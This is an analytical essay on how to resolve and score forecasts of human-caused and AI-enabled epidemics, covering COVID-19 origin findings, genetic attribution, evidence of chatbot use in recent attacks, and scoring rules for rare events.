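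By the end of 2024, five years after the first cases, two agencies had declared in favour of a research-related incident. The answer in the table is still no because neither declaration amounted to "highly likely" and there was no scientific consensus. If the organisers had accepted "more likely than not" and ignored opposing declarations, the answer would have been yes.

The CIA's change of mind also shows that forecasting an agency's finding involves forecasting its internal decisions, which even an expert on coronaviruses could miss. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not result from new intelligence. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, the outgoing director had asked analysts to make a clear determination.

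Politics affected the White House's position more directly. The White House's website *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of Covid-19. According to Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (August 2026), the site offers no new scientific study and mostly repeats a House subcommittee's December 2024 report. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence went further and published documents under a title that blamed US-funded research in Wuhan. A question that used "the US government" as its resolution source would resolve yes today, and a later administration could reverse that answer.

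An international body can also give conflicting answers. ContagionLive's *An "UnLikely" Source of SARS-CoV-2 Remains a Possibility* reported that in 2021 a study team convened by the World Health Organization rated a laboratory escape "extremely unlikely". On the day the team's report came out, the organisation's director-general said all hypotheses remained open. A question-writer who had named the World Health Organization as the source for resolution would have had to choose between the two statements. The organisation's advisory group has since issued a final report, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19’s origin* reported that further answers may depend on whether countries share data.

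More time may not settle the dispute over COVID-19's origin. US intelligence officials told reporters that it may never end because China has not cooperated (CP24, 2025). Koblentz (2024), a biosecurity scholar who considers a natural origin most likely, told a Senate committee that it would be difficult to reach a definitive conclusion that both sides would accept. Some of the American evidence is also secret. In November 2026, a retired CIA officer was still challenging the intelligence director's office over its claim that it could release no more records (Kamb, 2026).

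### What a panel would have made of Covid-19

Between December 2023 and February 2024, Good Judgment's superforecasters, including several scientists and doctors, exchanged more than 750 comments on the origin of Covid-19. Their final forecast was 74% for natural spread from an animal, 25% for a research accident and 1% for anything else, including a deliberate release. On these figures, the tournament's fractional resolution rule would have counted Covid-19 as roughly a quarter of a laboratory escape, although the 25% also includes infections during fieldwork.

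The forecasters' combined probability of a natural origin was fairly stable. It began at 73% and fell to 67% after the client who commissioned the survey questioned them and sent them readings on both sides, then recovered as they re-examined genomic studies and base rates. But individual forecasts did not converge: they formed two clusters, and ten of the 54 forecasters still thought an accident was the most likely cause after ten weeks of discussion.

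When panellists' answers fall into two clusters, the result depends heavily on how they are combined. Suppose 44 panellists say 15% and ten say 70%. The average is 25% and the median is 15%, so the same panel could record 0.25 of an event or only 0.15.

The choice of panellists matters even more, because an organiser could produce almost any fraction by inviting the right people. The economist Andrew Levin estimated from a statistical analysis that the evidence favours a laboratory leak by 14,900 to 1, while many virologists find the case for an animal origin overwhelming. Virologists, the obvious choice for a panel, have no special expertise in judging how Chinese officials behaved, which Good Judgment reports was its forecasters' biggest disagreement. The forecasters roughly agreed on how often viruses jump from animals, but differed on whether the officials acted like people hiding an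 accident or like any authoritarian government in a crisis it did not control.

### What scientists can learn from a genome

Genetic forensics compares a pathogen's genome with other genomes to work out what the pathogen is and where it came from. Scientists can look for features that evolution would be unlikely to produce, such as a gene from an unrelated organism. They can also place the pathogen on a family tree, and sometimes narrow the search to particular laboratory stocks. In the anthrax case, investigators identified a few rare variants in the spores and searched for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. Only eight samples had all the variants they tested for, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask in Ivins's care. Other people had access to that flask, and the review committee thought the Justice Department had overstated the link between the flask and the spores.

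If an organism was engineered, scientists can also try to identify who designed it. In the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, a public competition held in 2020, entrants trained software to guess which laboratory had built a piece of DNA. The best entry's first guess among more than 1,000 laboratories was right about four times in five. This accuracy may not carry over to an attack. The DNA came from laboratories that had openly deposited their work in a shared collection, and a lone attacker would have no such record. The competition also used small pieces of laboratory DNA rather than whole viruses.

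Genetic evidence can point to a human release even when the pathogen wasn't engineered. The influenza virus that spread in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, although influenza viruses normally change from year to year. It had most likely been kept frozen since then. Scientists still can't tell from its genome whether it escaped from a laboratory or from a vaccine trial.

The genome of an unmodified virus that was recently circulating in animals may reveal very little about how the first person caught it. "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, concluded that the Covid-19 virus was not a laboratory construct, and nearly all US intelligence agencies later agreed that it was probably not engineered. Neither conclusion rules out a leak, because a laboratory can lose control of a natural virus that it collected. Good Judgment's forecasters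 said they would change their minds if someone found an ancestor of the virus or a definitive animal host, or if records showed that Chinese researchers had ordered matching DNA sequences. Some of the decisive evidence would therefore come from records that their holders can withhold. Investigators also cannot reliably infer intent from a genome, so even a perfect genetic match would not distinguish an attack from an accident.

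### Weighing the two kinds of error

Under a strict rule, some real attacks and leaks resolve as no. Under a loose one, some natural outbreaks resolve as yes because a government or a group of experts blames somebody. Write h for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic and n for that of a natural one. If the rule catches a share s of the human-caused epidemics and wrongly blames people for a share f of the natural ones, the chance of a yes is approximately

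P(yes) = h × s + n × f.

The median expert forecast a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This example assumes that natural epidemics of that size have a 4% annual chance, roughly their frequency since 1918. If a strict rule counts half of the human-caused epidemics before its deadline and no natural ones, the probability of a yes is 0.15%. If a loose rule counts all of the human-caused epidemics but also one natural epidemic in 20, the probability is 0.5%, and two-fifths of the yes answers are wrong. Forecasters with identical beliefs about the danger would therefore give probabilities more than three times apart, depending on the rule.

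False positives are easy to underestimate because f looks small. When the event being forecast is rare, even a slight tendency to blame people for natural outbreaks can produce a large share of the yes answers. This is a good reason to keep RAND's requirement of a broad scientific consensus, even though people may disagree about what counts as "broad".

A strict rule would probably miss state programmes more often than small groups, because a state has more power to withhold records and more reason to do so. The Soviet government hid the Sverdlovsk leak for 13 years, whereas the Oregon commune fell apart within a year, though two cases are weak evidence. This bias matters most at high death tolls, where the tournament's superforecasters expected most attacks to come from states. A question that also requires proof that AI helped would miss still more cases.

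Question-writers can reduce both errors by setting a separate, later deadline for the finding. RAND's question closes on 1 January 2030. If the declarations must exist by that day and an engineered virus began to spread in mid-2029, investigators would have to attribute it almost immediately. None of the four cases suggests that they could do so unless the attacker claimed responsibility. A deadline ten years after the outbreak would have allowed enough time for Oregon and the anthrax letters, but not for an admission about Sverdlovsk. The organisers could ask a panel for a provisional fraction after two years, so that forecasters get some feedback while they wait.

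Question writers should ask about engineering, release and intent separately. A panel could then give, for example, a 25% probability that Covid-19 came from a research accident and less than 1% that it was released deliberately, without having to decide whether one government's low-confidence judgement makes the pandemic "human-caused". The organisers would still have to name the panellists and specify how to combine their answers before an outbreak, because afterwards most qualified people will already have taken a side.

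## Establishing that AI contributed to an attack

To resolve a question about "AI-enabled" bioterrorism, investigators must establish AI's role in the attack as well as that someone released a pathogen on purpose. "AI-enabled" can mean that the attacker *used* an AI system at some point while preparing, that the system gave *material help* because the attacker relied on its output, or that AI was *necessary* because the attack would have failed or never begun without it.

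A consistent forecaster should rate AI use as at least as likely as material help from AI, and material help as at least as likely as AI being necessary for the attack. The second comparison holds only if encouragement counts as material help, since a chatbot could persuade a wavering man to attack without teaching him anything. The gap between use and material help will probably grow. ChatGPT alone receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. If almost everyone consults chatbots, almost every attacker will have done so too, and a question that requires only use will become a question about attacks in general.

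| Meaning | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Chat logs or testimony | The developer, police who search the attacker's devices, accomplices |
| Material help | The system's answers, matched with what the attacker did | The developer and police for the answers, forensic laboratories for the weapon, a court if there is a trial |
| Necessity | What the attacker could have done without AI | Nobody directly; investigators can examine his training, accomplices and other sources |

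The developer often sees the evidence first. In September 2026 Hungarian police arrested a 16-year-old who had discussed violent attacks with a chatbot, though his threats did not involve biology. 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026) reports that the American company running the chatbot had told the FBI, which told the Hungarian police. Companies don't always report such evidence. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), describing the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI blocked users but did not report the requests to the police, and Digi24 adds that no US law required it to.

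A developer's logs may also be incomplete or hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic has many of their messages but does not assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, a platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so neither developer would have had the full record. If somebody runs a model on their own computer, the developer may have no record.

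Anthropic also estimated how much two of its weaker models had helped a researcher working on bird flu, who had exchanged thousands of messages with them. It judged the uplift limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. That is plausible for weak models, but outsiders can't check it without the messages, and a developer has an interest in finding that its product made little difference.

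### Attacks in which investigators reported AI use

Matthew Livelsberger's use of AI to help plan an attack is well documented. On 1 January 2025 Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Within a week the sheriff announced "clear evidence" that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he had asked about explosive targets, ammunition and the legality of fireworks, and that police had not finished examining his laptop, phone and watch.

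OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings. It also said it was working with law enforcement (Carrier Management, 2025). The reply is better evidence that ChatGPT wasn't necessary than that it didn't help, because a chatbot can save someone a long and perhaps unsuccessful search through public sources. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio calls the difference between asking a chatbot and searching for the information yourself "pretty stark". But we don't know whether Livelsberger, a trained soldier, would have found the same information without ChatGPT, or whether he needed it. TechSpot called ChatGPT "instrumental in ensuring the explosion succeeded", a much stronger claim than the sheriff made.

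In the Palm Springs case, a human accomplice may have supplied the same knowledge as the chatbot. Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic there on 17 May 2025, killing himself and injuring others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched explosives in January. Three days later, Daniel Park came to stay with him. Prosecutors alleged that Park had shipped him large quantities of an explosive ingredient and that the two men ran experiments in a garage. Investigators also found handwritten explosive formulas at Park's home, Kyabram Free Press reported.

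Bartkus could have learned what he needed from the chatbot, from Park, from the experiments or from all three. Even material help is hard to establish, because investigators can't be sure that he followed the chatbot's answers. Analysis of the blast site could not conclusively show that the bomb contained the chemical he had asked about, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Bartkus and Livelsberger both died, so neither can explain himself or stand trial.

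A car explosion at Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people. *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that India's federal investigators alleged in their chargesheet that one of the accused had asked ChatGPT about building rockets, a different weapon from the one used in the attack. A question that counts AI use by anyone in the plot would resolve yes, but one that requires AI to have helped with the attack itself might well resolve no.

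The allegation in a Florida case is closer to material help. The state's attorney general says that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. The claim is based on an initial review of the chat logs, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). If a court finds that the accused man followed the answers, they would count as material help under almost any definition. That finding wouldn't show that he needed them, since many people have carried out mass shootings without a chatbot.

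AI can make an attacker less effective. Former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told a Cambridge researcher that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder.

Published counts of AI-enabled attacks mostly record whether AI was used. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports such as The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025), lists the Palm Springs bombing as a case in which someone "allegedly used" a chatbot for research. An automatically written entry, OECD's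 *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), instead calls AI's role "pivotal" because chatbots gave attackers useful information. The entry doesn't cover what the attackers would have done without chatbots, so a question about whether AI was necessary should not rely on such entries.

### Biological and toxin cases

As of October 2026, the public record contains no completed biological attack with reported AI use. Transformer wrote in early 2026 that AI-enabled biological attacks had not happened. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) describes terrorists' unconventional weapons since 2001 as crude and of low lethality.

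The closest terrorist case is an alleged plot in India to poison people with ricin, a plant toxin. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two others in November 2025. According to *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment by the private security firm Indago, the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT for research but also had detailed instructions from a handler in Islamic State's Khorasan branch. Shortly after the arrests, ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reported that police were still trying to find out how pure the substance was and what he meant to do with it. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the toxin, according to Alexe's *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026).

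The case would count under a question about AI use in plots, but there is little evidence that AI was necessary. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. That is almost one a year, mostly before chatbots existed, so a ricin plot in 2025 would not have been surprising even without AI. The plot also could not have met the definition of an epidemic, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person.

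Chat logs may do little to establish that AI contributed to an attack, as an alleged domestic poisoning shows. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a North Carolina man claims that his wife used ChatGPT to plan his murder, and his complaint includes screenshots of a conversation about a poisonous plant. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI in California alleges*.

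### Putting AI in the condition

Question-writers can use a conditional forecast to avoid having to prove that AI contributed to a particular attack. The forecast measures AI's contribution as the difference between an epidemic's probability with and without some AI capability. To resolve the question, judges have to establish whether the epidemic happened and whether AI reached the capability. They don't need the attacker's chat logs, so the forecast also covers attackers who deleted theirs.

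Take the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts of 0.3% a year and, if AI reached the stated capabilities, 1.5%. If 0.3% is the risk without those capabilities, they add 1.2 percentage points. As a share of the higher risk, this is

excess share = (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%.

Over 1,000 years at each level of risk, we would expect three epidemics without the capabilities and 15 with them. We can't determine from this calculation which 12 of the 15 are the additional ones.

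The share depends only on the ratio of the two risks. Righetti's estimated rise in risk from 0.15% to 1.0% gives a share of 85%. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed his model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, which imply 83%. A rise from 0.003% to 0.015% would give 80%, so two people can roughly agree on the share even if their estimates of the risks differ by a factor of 50 or more.

A share calculated from medians also may not match what a typical forecaster believes. Suppose three experts think AI would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4% and from 2% to 4%. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the study, but the shares of risk the experts attribute to AI are 93%, 25% and 50%. The median share is therefore 50%, not the 80% calculated from the medians. Organisers would do better to calculate each person's share before taking the median.

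### Applying the share to a single attack

Suppose that AI reaches the stated capabilities and a human-caused epidemic follows. It takes several assumptions to conclude that there is an 80% chance the epidemic would not have happened without those capabilities.

The two forecasts must differ only in the AI capabilities they assume. If the experts also assumed cheaper laboratory equipment, and that alone would have raised the risk from 0.3% to 0.6%, AI would account for only 0.9 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 60%.

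The 80% figure also assumes that AI prevents no epidemics. It might prevent some, for example by giving an attacker bad advice or by leading a company to report him to the police. If AI prevented a third of the epidemics that would have happened without it, those epidemics would account for only 0.2 points of the 1.5% risk, instead of 0.3. The other 1.3 points, or 87%, would come from epidemics that needed AI. So 80% is a minimum if the forecasts are otherwise right.

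We must also know nothing that distinguishes this epidemic from the average one. The 80% covers accidents as well as attacks. If half of the original 0.3% came from accidents and AI left that risk unchanged, the share for deliberate epidemics would be 89%. That share would change again once investigators identified the attacker. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the proportion of people with laboratory biology PhDs who could make a virus from 20% to 40% and doesn't change how often they try. Among science graduates without such a PhD, the proportion rises from 1% to 11%, and they also try twice as often. With his other inputs unchanged, these figures imply an excess share of 50% for an attacker with the PhD and about 95% for a graduate without one, so an overall share of 85% would be wrong for both.

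Even then, the share only measures how often AI was necessary for an epidemic to pass the death threshold within the forecast period. If an attack in 2028 would have happened in 2030 without AI, AI counts as necessary in a one-year forecast but not in a ten-year forecast. If an attack killed 200,000 people with AI and would have killed 50,000 without it, AI was necessary for passing the threshold of 100,000 deaths but not for the attack. AI could also have given material help in more than 80% of epidemics, because it may help people who would have succeeded anyway.

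### What one epidemic could show

When a forecasting question puts AI capabilities in its condition, no single event can confirm or refute the claim about AI, because we would never see what would have happened in that same year without those capabilities.

Someone might think there is a 10% chance that capable AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic to 1.5%, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 0.3%. If the capabilities arrive and an epidemic follows within a year, she should raise the 10% to about 36%, because an epidemic is five times as likely if AI raises the risk. She would still think AI probably makes no difference. A sceptic could also decide that the risk without AI had always been higher than 0.3%. If the year passes without an epidemic, her 10% falls only to 9.9%.

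Organisers can add a separate question about whether attackers' use of AI has been documented, which investigators have been able to establish within days of an attack. A positive answer would show that attackers had used AI, but not how many of them would have succeeded without it.

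## Scoring forecasts of events that may never happen

Even if organisers agree on how to count deaths, trace an outbreak and judge what AI contributed, there may never be an outbreak to apply the rules to. The median expert in the 2025 study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If that is right, the year will almost certainly pass without one, and people who said 0.03%, 0.3% or 3% will all look about equally accurate. The experts also gave a higher figure of 1.5%, conditional on AI reaching certain capabilities, and nobody can score it unless AI reaches them. Most of the people who made the tournament's forecasts for 2100 won't live to see them resolved.

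### Grading a probability

Forecasts should be graded with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The most obvious formula, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an epidemic, 0 for no epidemic), is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes the chance is 0.3% would expect an error of about 0.006 if she forecast 0.3%, but only 0.003 if she forecast zero.

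The Brier score is proper, and simply squares the distance:

Brier score = (p − x)²,

where p is the forecast, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. The US intelligence community's research agency used it in the tournaments of 2011 to 2015 that produced the first superforecasters, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. (Some versions add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every Brier figure below.)

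If a forecaster says p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and the second is due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. A forecaster who gives an epidemic a 1.5% chance when the true probability is 0.3% has an expected penalty of (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144. One who gives an election result a 60% chance when the true probability is 50% has an expected penalty of 0.01, about 70 times as much. The score therefore penalizes a modest error on one ordinary election question more than a fivefold error about an epidemic, even though the latter overstates expected deaths by at least 1,200 a year.

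The logarithmic score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The table compares the two rules for forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5%.

| | Brier, said 0.3% | Brier, said 1.5% | Log, said 0.3% | Log, said 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a year without an epidemic | 0.000009 | 0.000225 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
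| Score in a year with an epidemic | 0.994 | 0.970 | 5.81 | 4.20 |
| Expected penalty for error if the truth is 0.3% | 0 | 0.000144 | 0 | 0.0072 |
| Expected penalty for error if the truth is 1.5% | 0.000144 | 0 | 0.0122 | 0 |

The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for forecasting 1.5% when the true probability is 0.3% as for forecasting 0.3% when it is 1.5%. The logarithmic score penalizes the underestimate more heavily. The two scores differ most for a forecast of zero. If an epidemic then happens, that forecast gets a Brier score of 1, barely worse than a forecast of 0.3% would get, but its logarithmic penalty is infinite.

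### What quiet years can tell us

Neither scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the forecasters who said 0.3% and 1.5% will have given that outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%, a ratio of only 1.012.

If the same two people forecast the same risks every year, the ratios multiply. The number of quiet years n that would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one is given by

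(0.997 / 0.985)^n = 10,

which makes n about 190. A single epidemic would favour 1.5% by five to one, cancelling the evidence from about 133 quiet years. And even if 0.3% were correct, there would be a 43% chance of at least one epidemic during the 190 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for two centuries, which hardly anyone who worries about AI believes.

Organisers could collect the evidence faster by asking about 190 unrelated rare events in a single year, which would test whether people exaggerate small probabilities in general. But someone good at forecasting volcanic eruptions and coups may still be wrong about how many people could make a virus.

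### Paying people to predict each other

When a question won't be resolved for decades, organisers can reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The method also works for questions that can never be resolved, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it immediately.

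Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other may not lead them towards the truth. Three forecasters who win a prize only if they agree could all write down zero. Karger and colleagues argue that including one forecaster whom everyone knows to be diligent can prevent this, because the others can match her only by working out what a careful person would conclude. They assume that careful people expect each other to reach the same answer. Careful people have good reason not to expect that on the risk of engineered pandemics, since few people in the tournament changed their minds after months of discussion.

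In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, measured by Brier score, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes were decided by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the control group's. When each person's whole range of estimates was scored, the people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel.

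The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort, but its task was easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so the forecasts that others were trying to predict were tied to real outcomes. On a question about 2100, neither team would be rewarded based on what happened.

Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict a group's opinion, so it can't penalise a mistake that the whole group makes. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. Suppose she estimates the annual risk at 0.3%, expects the other team to say 1.5%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Her best answer is (0.3 + 3 × 1.5) /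 4, or 1.2%, so the organisers see only a quarter of the difference between her estimate and the answer she expects from the other team.

Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong track records, who should have less reason to expect bias in each other, but those records come mostly from short-run geopolitical questions. The researchers also recognise that forecasters may leave out information they think the other team lacks, and suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This approach works for an obscure news article but not for facts that biosecurity specialists deliberately keep to themselves.

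Past results can also make it too easy to guess what the other team will say. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the tournament's published medians give later forecasters an obvious starting point. If a second tournament produced similar medians, we wouldn't know whether forecasters had reached them independently or had looked up the first set.

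### Grading people on questions that resolve sooner

Organisers can also test forecasters on short-run questions and give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who are accurate. Distinguishing skill from luck takes around 100 questions, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the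 public.

But one group forecast AI progress more accurately than the other. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
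| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one, which is stronger evidence than 190 years without an epidemic would give about epidemic risk. But the same rapid progress in language models produced all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It is still a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how soon AI will reach a given capability, but not their forecasts of how that capability would change the risk of an epidemic. The experts were also no better at forecasting technology in general. Both groups expected clean energy to advance faster than it did, and the experts missed by more on the cost of green hydrogen and on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would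 capture from the air.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. For unlikely events, a prediction of no change is almost impossible to beat until one occurs. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the medians did not clearly beat the trend algorithm, and the evidence that they beat the no-change algorithm was weak.

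Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. We therefore can't use track records to choose between the superforecasters' 0.01% and the experts' 1% for human extinction from an engineered pathogen. We could have if, for example, the most accurate participants had all given low estimates. Skill at short-run questions may not carry over to catastrophes. But there were only 38 questions, and several depended on the same trend, so a modest correlation could have been missed. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is about how many declared international health emergencies will have killed at least 10,000 people, and both groups expected about two.

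Short-run questions may fail to settle a disagreement even when forecasters choose them for that purpose. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director describes a later project in which 22 people argued about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but on average they expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups expected many of the same things to happen by 2030 and disagreed about what would come later.

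### Asking for very small probabilities

Scoring a forecast of 0.3% is useful only if the number reflects what the forecaster believes. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their chances when asked to think about them. Simply asking experts about an engineered epidemic may therefore raise their estimates.

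The format also seems to matter, since the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when answering in odds than in percentages. The odds version came with examples, including a one in ten million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. These examples may have lowered the answers, and a percentage scale may raise them, so the experiment doesn't show which format is more accurate. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". When the Institute announced its accuracy results, it listed better methods for low probabilities among its forthcoming work.

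Researchers could compare question formats by asking people about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, and seeing which format produces the most accurate estimates. But lightning deaths have a long statistical record and engineered epidemics have none, so the best format for one might not be the best for the other.

The ratio between an expert's two estimates may be no more reliable than the estimates themselves. The median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% without capable AI and 1.5% with it, five times as high. If the way the organisers asked the question doubled both estimates, the ratio would still be right. But if it added 0.2 percentage points to each, the underlying estimates would be 0.1% and 1.3%, and the ratio would be 13. Nobody has shown which kind of error experts make.

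### Whether ungraded probabilities should guide policy

Some critics conclude that governments should not rely on such numbers. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined forecasts of catastrophic terrorism for the Department of Defense. Its report *Rare Events* (2009) concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. Terrorism is harder to model than earthquakes because attackers adapt to what defenders do. The information theorist Alon Orlitsky went further at a workshop, arguing that one-off events such as a nuclear incident are impossible to predict (National Academies, *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance*, 2022).

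JASON saw one possible approach, which was to test a model on small, frequent attacks and extrapolate to large ones. Its example used records of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006, in which the number of attacks falls smoothly as the death toll rises. On the fitted curve, multiplying the death toll by ten makes an attack with exactly that toll about 240 times less likely, and an attack with at least that toll about 24 times less likely. JASON calculated a 7% chance per decade of an attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001, which killed 2,749 people.

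Extending the same curve to 100,000 deaths gives about 0.005% a year, one-sixtieth of the median expert's estimate for a human-caused epidemic. This is weak evidence that the experts' estimate is too high. Their estimate includes accidents and attacks by states, which the terrorism records don't. Most of the deaths in those records were caused by bombs and guns, which don't spread from person to person. JASON itself warned that the curve would miss a kind of attack too rare to appear in the data, and gave nuclear weapons as a possible example. Extrapolation only works if large attacks have the same causes as small ones, and we can't check that until a large one happens.

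Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of accuracy, and that forecasts of human extinction from AI have none of these. Forecasts of epidemics are easier to justify because they can at least draw on a history of natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks and failed attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They do not object to forecasting as research, but think that a government restricting what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a reason they can examine.

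They also argue that a track record could never reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They estimate that we would need about 100 million forecasts from each forecaster under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first scores better.

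These numbers are so large because the two people answer different questions, and luck on everyday events outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions under the Brier score, with about 1,000 of them on rare events. That is still far more than any tournament has asked, but asking that many would be difficult in practice rather than impossible.

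Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upwards. They say an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic penalty for wrongly saying zero is infinite. More accurately, as they explain in a footnote, she should report the average of the probabilities she considers possible. That average can be far from what she thinks most likely. The forecaster in an earlier example said 0.3% although she thought large attacks were probably impossible. The average is the right number for cost-benefit analysis, since the expected deaths depend on it, but her 0.3% doesn't mean that she has measured a steady risk of that size.

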